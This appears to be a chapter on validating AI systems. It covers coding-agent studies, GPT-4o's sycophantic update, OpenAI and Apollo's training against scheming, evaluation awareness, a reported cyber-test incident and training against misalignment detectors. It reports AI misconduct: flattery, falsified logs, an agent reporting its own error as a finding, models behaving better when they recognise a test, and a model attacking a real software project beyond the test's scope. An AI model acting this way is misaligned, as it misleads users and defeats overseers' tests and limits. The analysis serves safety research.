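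The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that the new code was not much worse. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but the number of all pull requests rose by more.

He and colleagues read this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A fault that miscalculates one invoice in a thousand may go unnoticed for months, and whoever finds it may write a new fix instead of reverting the old change. Reverts also come some time after the code they undo, so their share looks low while output is growing fast. He and colleagues cite *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that developers later rewrite more of the code that agents contribute.

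Merges at the company also came to involve less human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% before the push to 68% by the end, when AI reviewers covered 84%. The share with any comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. METR could treat a merge decision as evidence because it paid maintainers to read the code. At this company, nearly a third of the pull requests had no human reader except perhaps their author, and for those a merge is weak evidence that a maintainer would have been satisfied.

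### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies later stages of the same process. It combines public activity on GitHub, where developers share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools, for a sample of more than 100,000 developers. It matches each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when the tools were less common. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all the tools up to and including autonomous agents.

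| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counted commits would report a gain of 180%, and one who counted releases a gain of 30%. The economists' explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with equal weights, if AI multiplies the code by *A* and human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

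(½*A*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights.

A release can contain more than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues therefore also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

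### The newest models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested more recent models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as analysing data, designing a chart and planning a research project, and graded the results against the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

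That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The experiment would have passed a check that it had run and produced a report.

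In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the employee standard. The agents did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding, than on tasks that called for judgement.

The result partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the staff remove every task a model masters, models will keep failing the remaining tasks no matter how much of the work they already do.

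### Which measure comes nearest to validation?

The hidden tests are a useful form of verification. If an agent's repair fails a fair test, it has not solved the problem, and no maintainer needs to spend time on it.

METR's review by maintainers comes nearest to engineering validation of a coding agent. It asked some of the agent's immediate users, the people who would have to maintain its code, whether they would accept it. Some of their reasons for refusing were things that no test had specified. But the review was a simulation that used old problems and hypothetical decisions, and the agent had no chance to respond to criticism. Epoch's assessment has the same strength for office work, and its judges, unlike METR's, had a use for the results.

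The company that He's team studied is the real setting that METR's review lacked, but merges and reverts are weak evidence of whether the code met anyone's needs. App use reflects the public's needs more closely, but it depends on advertising, price and luck too, and nobody can trace it to an agent's repair.

A randomised trial can measure directly whether an agent helps its users. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Such trials have since become harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done.

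A company with its own agents could come closer than any of these studies. Each month it could draw 50 merged pull requests at random, some by people and some by agents, and ask the engineers responsible for that code to review them without knowing the author. A year later it could check which of the 50 had caused faults for customers. This would mainly take engineers' time, which was already short at the company in He's study, where the number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

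## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, by giving it to a small number of users and recording their reactions. This test was more realistic than METR's, in which maintainers reviewed old problems and their decisions had no practical effect. The users liked the update, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. A sycophantic model fits its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

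### The release and the withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could tell that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

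Users had posted many examples of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

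Before the update, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out at the time.

### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations.

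Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose training scores every reply for quality and for users' approval, then takes a weighted average. An honest reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval a fifth of the weight, the honest reply still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change adds another fifth, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Developers who tested the two changes one at a time would have seen no problem.

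The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that, before this update, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, so OpenAI would have had to look at users' reactions to see what the training had achieved.

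Other companies' models have the same tendency in milder forms. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did so at least some of the time.

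### What OpenAI knew before the release

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then used a live trial to choose one version, known internally as HH, and expert testers examined it.

| Check | What it measured | Result | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Held-out validation |
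| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model would help a malicious user do harm | Good | Verification |
| Live trial | Thumbs up or down, choices between two replies, usage | Users preferred HH and came back more often | Verification against a proxy objective |
| Expert testers | Whether replies felt helpful and respectful in use | Some felt that HH was slightly off | Partial engineering validation |

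OpenAI described its offline evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". They count as held-out validation if the model was not trained on their prompts. None of the offline evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases tested for sycophancy, so good results on them gave no information about it.

The safety evaluations were verification, because they compared the model with a standard it had to meet. The Model Spec's rule against flattery was also a written requirement, but OpenAI had no release test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had written the right requirement but not checked whether the model met it, so this part of the failure was simpler than the one at Warsaw, where the braking logic met its written conditions.

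The live trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one. The test measured users' approval of the new version, OpenAI's proxy for whether it helped them. It was therefore not engineering validation, even though it involved real people asking their own questions in the product they normally used.

The expert testers were not typical users. They knew the Model Spec well, so they were partly verifying the model against it by eye. Their work still comes closest to engineering validation, because they could object to anything they noticed in a conversation, including faults nobody had written a test for.

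The two accounts differ on what these testers reported. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. Either way, OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' doubts, and it released HH because the trial users had liked it.

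### Why a realistic trial missed the fault

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says ChatGPT is meant to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". A user might ask whether to leave a steady job and put their savings into a cafe. If ChatGPT calls the plan brilliant, the user may click thumbs-up that evening and lose the money a year later, but the trial would record only the click.

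The training reward also included thumbs-up clicks. The trial therefore used new conversations to measure something that training had already increased, much as testing the hospital algorithm on more patients' bills would have repeated the error in its label. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people preferred HH.

OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, but the trial also measured how often people came back each day, and HH did well on that too. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have come to depend on it. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more, but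 frequent use is not a safe measure of benefit in either case.

A later Stanford University experiment, published in *Science* in March 2026 and described in Lee's Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), tested the effect of flattery directly. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. The sycophantic version would therefore have scored better in a live trial based on ratings and return visits, even though it gave worse advice.

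Trial users had liked the model, but the public complained about it within two days. One plausible reason is that a compliment that pleases users in a single comparison irritates them when it is repeated. Another is that a trial averages over all its users, while the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who could describe the problem in their own words.

Their complaints served as an accidental but incomplete validation. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that "the last couple of" updates had this fault (VentureBeat, 2025), but the earlier one had not provoked enough protest for OpenAI to withdraw it. People laughed at the praise for soggy cereal, but a user whose delusion the chatbot confirms has little reason to complain. The New York Times found nearly 50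 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though it did not attribute most of these crises to a particular version.

### The case for releasing it

OpenAI's decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. It had only a few testers, their objection was a feeling, and people who test every version of a product often dislike a change just because it is new. A company that held back every update that made someone uneasy would deny hundreds of millions of people many improvements.

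Suppose that five of 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about four of those five but also about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only four of their 23 warnings are justified, so a manager who overrode every warning would be right about five times out of six. OpenAI could also reverse a release in about a day, which reduced the harm a mistake could do, although 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

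The users' approval in the live trial should have made OpenAI slightly more worried, but this defence treats it as a reason to discount the testers' warning. The testers suspected that the model was sycophantic, and a model with that fault is more likely to win users' approval. Suppose that 90% of faulty updates would win a live trial, but only 60% of sound ones. Among updates that worry the testers and then win, we would expect 3.6 faulty ones for every 11.4 sound ones, so a win raises the chance of a fault from 17% to 24%.

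A 24% chance of a serious fault justifies looking further, though not abandoning an update. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It could also have delayed the release for a week and asked people outside the team to read a few hundred of the trial conversations, or written a quick test for the one quality the testers had doubts about.

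### What OpenAI changed, and later measurements

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, including problems with personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It would offer some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback. The company planned to improve its live trials and give long-term satisfaction more weight.

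OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) contains the first results. The offline score comes from a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out sycophantic replies.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
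| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

The fast model's offline score for sycophancy was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and the live measurements fell by similar amounts. That agreement is reassuring because a model may recognise a fixed test more easily than an ordinary conversation. The live figures came from early A/B tests in which OpenAI scored a random sample of replies, so it had begun to use these tests to look for sycophancy.

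OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same kind of grader produced the later results, any subtler flattery that it failed to detect would have survived training and gone undetected in both tests. For factual errors, OpenAI found that its automatic grader agreed with human judges 75% of the time. It reported no such comparison for sycophancy, and none of the studies reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) had measured whether people perceived the models' replies as sycophantic.

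Researchers also count different things as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one benchmark that measures how quickly a model gives up its position under pressure, and another that measures how far it validates a user's flattering self-image. A model could improve on the first benchmark without improving on the second.

In October 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at a related task, detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's later tests address that weakness by simulating extended conversations with difficult users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no significant change from the previous model on emotional reliance, a harm distinct from sycophancy that thumbs-up ratings can also fail to reveal.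 It adds that staff reviewed safety during live experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on the same kind of test.

These results are good evidence that the models improved, but weaker evidence about the release process, because they don't show what the company would do if testers again disliked a version that users loved. The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. The next month's update made ChatGPT warmer, and Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could encourage unhealthy attachment. Warmth is not necessarily flattery, though, and Fortune (2026) reports that users of the later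 models can adjust how warm they are.

In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records may show whether testers' doubts have stopped a release since HH.

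## Held-out tests of training against scheming

OpenAI could see GPT-4o's flattery by reading its conversations, because the model did not hide it. A scheming model would be harder to catch. Meinke, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, describes scheming as covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, while hiding one's real abilities and aims. Meinke works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for such behaviour.

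OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers it up, and so looks as law-abiding as an honest trader while making more money. If the firm sends this trader on an ethics course and its auditors then find no more violations, the trader may have reformed or may have learned what auditors look for. OpenAI and Apollo faced the same uncertainty when they trained two models not to scheme.

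### What the models learned

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they act. Nobody can observe a hidden goal directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. This is a proxy objective, because a model might hide a mistake without any further aim, and a scheming model might take no covert actions for a long time while it waits for a better opportunity.

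The researchers wrote a specification whose first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse a task and alert someone if it can't comply. The model may not break any of these rules for the sake of the greater good. The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about such rules before acting. OpenAI hoped the models would then behave well because of the principles, since punishing bad conduct alone might only teach them to be careful when watched.

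To test the result, the researchers used 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments, or simulated situations. In one, an agent records readings above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. In another, the agent has an impossible programming task and could claim to have finished.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
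| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, though a few serious failures remained. The last row comes from a separate OpenAI test built on conversations representative of ChatGPT's real traffic, where a model might, for example, falsely claim to have improved a user's code. The rate only halved in that test. OpenAI warns that the reductions aren't directly comparable because the two kinds of test use different methods, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller in this one.

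### Why this is harder than a random split

Suppose one team had written 1,000 scenarios, trained on 800 and tested on the other 200. If the team always put the temptation in an email from an impatient manager, a model could have learned to be honest whenever an impatient manager wrote to it. It would pass the 200 held-out scenarios but might still lie to a patient manager.

OpenAI and Apollo made this kind of shortcut much less useful by having different researchers build the test environments independently of the training ones, with different methods and imagined uses. This resembles external validation in medicine. Covert actions fell thirtyfold across 26 evaluations, which a rule about impatient managers would not have achieved. OpenAI also reports that the trained models quoted the specification in these unfamiliar situations and used it to decide what to do.

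However, there are fewer independent situations than runs. A thousand runs of the log test cover only one situation. Environments within an evaluation may also resemble each other, so the effective sample for judging how far the result generalises could be closer to 26 than to 180.

All the tests also resemble the training in that researchers looking for misconduct wrote the scenarios, gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, and recorded what it did. Every scenario was a test, just as every CoinRun level had a coin at the end. A model that learned "don't deceive anyone in a test" could therefore get the same score as one that learned "don't deceive anyone".

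That second rule requires evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The scenarios may be easy to recognise as tests. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that o3's reasoning in five of them contained the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had no part in building these tests, but the model seems to have associated its name with tests of deception in general.

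### How much could recognition explain?

The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks, so the awareness caused some of the good behaviour. After the anti-scheming training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which OpenAI says could explain part of the improvement.

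OpenAI's post gives the direction of these effects but not their size. For increased test recognition alone to explain the fall in covert actions from 13% of runs to 0.4%, o3 would have to start recognising about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly.

The models mentioned tests far less often in a related measurement. During an earlier stage of o3's training, meant to improve its abilities, the share of runs in which its reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Even if recognizing a test always prevented covert action, an increase of that size, spread evenly over all runs, would reduce a 13% rate of covert action only to 10.5%.

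But models probably recognise tests more often in some scenarios than in others. A scenario that tempts a model to cheat looks more like a test than one that doesn't, and only 13% of o3's runs originally involved covert action. If the model recognised tests mostly in those runs, an 18-point rise in recognition would be more than enough to prevent the covert action. OpenAI found some evidence of this clustering. On ordinary tests of ability, o3 never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. In a quiz where a high score would block the model's release, talk of being evaluated grew during training. When a *low* score would block release instead, such talk did not grow. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

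Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the released version, which had also received ordinary safety training. It counted instances of what it calls metagaming in both versions. This category is broader than recognizing a test and includes any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model.

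| Test | Metagaming | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately failing a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the quiz, misconduct and talk of oversight rose together. A model that notices a test can misjudge what the testers want, or misbehave anyway. In the log test, both almost disappeared. That looks like the best possible outcome, but OpenAI says the model could also have learned not to write such thoughts down, and that it is working on ways to tell the difference.

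### Newer models and the July incident

Evaluation awareness is still common in newer models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. The rate was highest in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown, where evaluators most need to know how a model would behave outside a test.

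The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has faced the same difficulty. In April 2026 it reported that in 7% of cases Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt that was already under way, while the newer Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

In a July 2026 test, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and in its reasoning it described the project's maintainer as a simulated character.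 The model was pursuing the task it had been given, so this was not clearly scheming, but it raises the same question about how much weight to give good conduct in a test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run they observed. Even when the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluator who had only questioned the model would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them.

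The team then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The two models that scored 0% differed in their reasoning. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

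Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better on the test, but they also recognised it as a test much more often. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains it.

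Awareness can also bias a test in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated. If the model attacks targets it believes are imaginary but might leave real ones alone, Astra's 32% could be too high as an estimate of how often it would attack real targets. But Mythos 5 had attacked a real maintainer whom it described as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings a simulation in its reasoning.

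### Tests made from real conversations

One way to reduce evaluation awareness is to stop inventing scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI has tried on four releases:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
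3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Count how often the replies show each kind of misconduct, and use these rates as a forecast.
5. After release, measure the same things in real traffic and compare.

The last step is unusual in this debate because it yields a prediction that later events may show to be wrong. Nobody can check the scores from the other tests in this way.

The researchers also measured whether GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in real conversations, simulated deployment, and a set of scheming tests from earlier research.

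| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise at least 97% of the scheming tests. This doesn't mean that it noticed every time while it was working, but a recent model can recognise such tests, whatever it writes in its reasoning. That removes one objection to the sceptical reading of the 2025 results.

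The forecasts were useful but rough. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from past conversations. Predicted rates were usually within a factor of five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

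Ordinary chats also give a model few chances to scheme. An agent that edits files and runs programs has more, but its next step depends on the state of the computer, which is difficult to recreate. Williams and colleagues gave a second model access to the original session and code and had it imitate the computer's responses. When a judging model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also describes a test setting whose transcripts no tested model could reliably tell from real deployment data. Realistic tests of agents therefore seem possible, at least for now.

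Outside evaluators have a harder time because companies usually can't share users' private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

### A change of disposition or of conduct in tests?

Someone who thinks the anti-scheming training worked can point to the variety of the tests. Each evaluation built by different people in a different way rules out some of the shortcuts a model might have learned. The rule "avoid deception" explains good conduct in all 26 evaluations, and the models cited that rule in their reasoning. Deception also fell by more than half in the chats that resembled real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. We also give people some credit for honesty without proof that they would be honest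 in every possible situation.

A sceptic can accept all these results and still say that the tests only verified the models' conduct against the specification under test conditions. A 27th evaluation would not help if a model recognised it as easily as the other 26. As with reward-seeking, more varied tests may even favour a model that has learned to recognise tests in general. If developers keep training until the tests show no covert actions, they turn the tests into development data, like any misalignment detector used to select models.

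The two readings predict different results when a model has a chance to deceive someone and doesn't think it is being tested. Researchers could take real agent sessions in which hiding a failure would have been tempting, and have o3 continue them with and without the anti-scheming training. If covert actions fell about thirtyfold there too, the training would have changed the model's disposition. If both versions behaved alike, it would have changed only how the model acts in tests it can recognise.

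This would not need many sessions. If the original model acted covertly in 13% of them, a model with the same disposition would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through 50 independent sessions without a covert action. The comparison has to include the original model because its rate in real sessions could be much lower than 13%, in which case the researchers would need more sessions.

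Researchers can also compare the two readings by removing all mention of tests from the models' reasoning. If the trained o3's rate then rises from 0.4% to 1%, test recognition explains little of the improvement, but if it rises to 12%, test recognition explains nearly all of it. A small rise would be weaker evidence than a large one, because the edit removes only the awareness that the model has written down.

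The chat results come closest so far to the first comparison, and they suggest an answer between the two readings. Training against scheming probably made the models more honest in general, but by much less than the thirtyfold figure implies. This estimate is uncertain because the chat results cover ordinary deception, such as false claims of success, rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal.

Real sessions are also limited as tests because few of them offer a model much to gain. UK AISI pointed out in November 2025 that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of including it. Evaluators can invent situations with higher stakes, but models recognise those most easily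 as tests.

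## The word "validation" in debates about AI alignment

The dispute over OpenAI's anti-scheming tests was about how much developers can learn from a test they have kept out of training. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have argued about this for years. An influential research agenda from 2015 used "validity" in the engineers' sense, but many later arguments use "validation" in the machine-learning sense.

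### Alignment as a validity problem

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides technical work on robustness into verification, validity, security and control. It explains the first two with Boehm's distinction between building the system right and building the right system. The article grew out of a 2015 conference, appeared in *AI Magazine* that year, and was the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

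Russell and colleagues describe a verification theorem as a statement that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements, ψ. The statistical guarantee for the spam filter has this form, apart from its 5% risk of error. Its φ is the assumption that future mail comes from the same population as the test messages, and its ψ is the requirement that the filter disagree with the labels on no more than 4.4% of that mail.

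A verified system can still fail people in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in practice, as when the company started selling the filter in Brazil, or the requirement ψ may be wrong, as when the labeller counted paid newsletters as spam. The article's own example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. If the robot can empty its container onto the floor, it will clean up the same dirt again and again. Testing it in a hundred new rooms would not expose this fault if the developers measured the dirt collected, because it would score well in every room.

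Nobody can prove a specification right in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to compare the specification with. Russell and his co-authors therefore treat the alignment of powerful systems with human values as a question of validity. They ask how a system's learned versions of human concepts will generalise in radically new contexts.

The article is less consistent about machine learning. It first discusses the guarantees of statistical learning theory under verification, noting that they mostly assume independent examples from one population. Later it refers to strong guarantees for machine learning as a topic highlighted under *validity*. This may be an editing slip, but the two headings overlap here. A proof that a model will generalise to new conditions would remove one reason for a verified system to fail, but it could not show that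 the requirement was right.

### Keeping a misalignment detector out of training

A misalignment detector is a test meant to distinguish models that pursue what their developers intended from models that don't. It could be a set of scenarios like OpenAI's, or a program that inspects a model's internal workings. Developers could penalise a model during training whenever it fails the test, or they could run the test only after training and discard any model that fails.

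Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that the first approach is doomed and the second is a good idea. He used an example to show why the two can have different effects even though both favour models that pass.

Suppose developers have a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and one idea in ten works. Their detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If they tried 100 typical ideas, they would expect these results:

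| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| 90 misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned. Developers who pick ideas at random, and start again whenever a model fails, therefore end up with an aligned model 50% of the time. Each attempt has an 18% chance of passing, so they need about 5.6 attempts on average.

Now suppose they penalize models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the detector is easy to fool, so that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training would probably make the small change needed to pass. All 100 models would then pass, but only 10 would be aligned, so the chance of alignment would be back to 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that this part isn't strictly a calculation, since nobody can be sure how a penalty would change training.

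He compares the two methods to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks people in the street to translate a sentence. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and passers-by who speak no French look up the translation.

Whether training against a detector works depends on whether it is easier for training to produce an aligned model or a misaligned one that passes the detector. If the detector were so good that being aligned was the easiest way to pass, training against it would work well.

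### Objections to the argument

MacDermott's numbers for the detector are optimistic, and he also gives a less favourable case. If only 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

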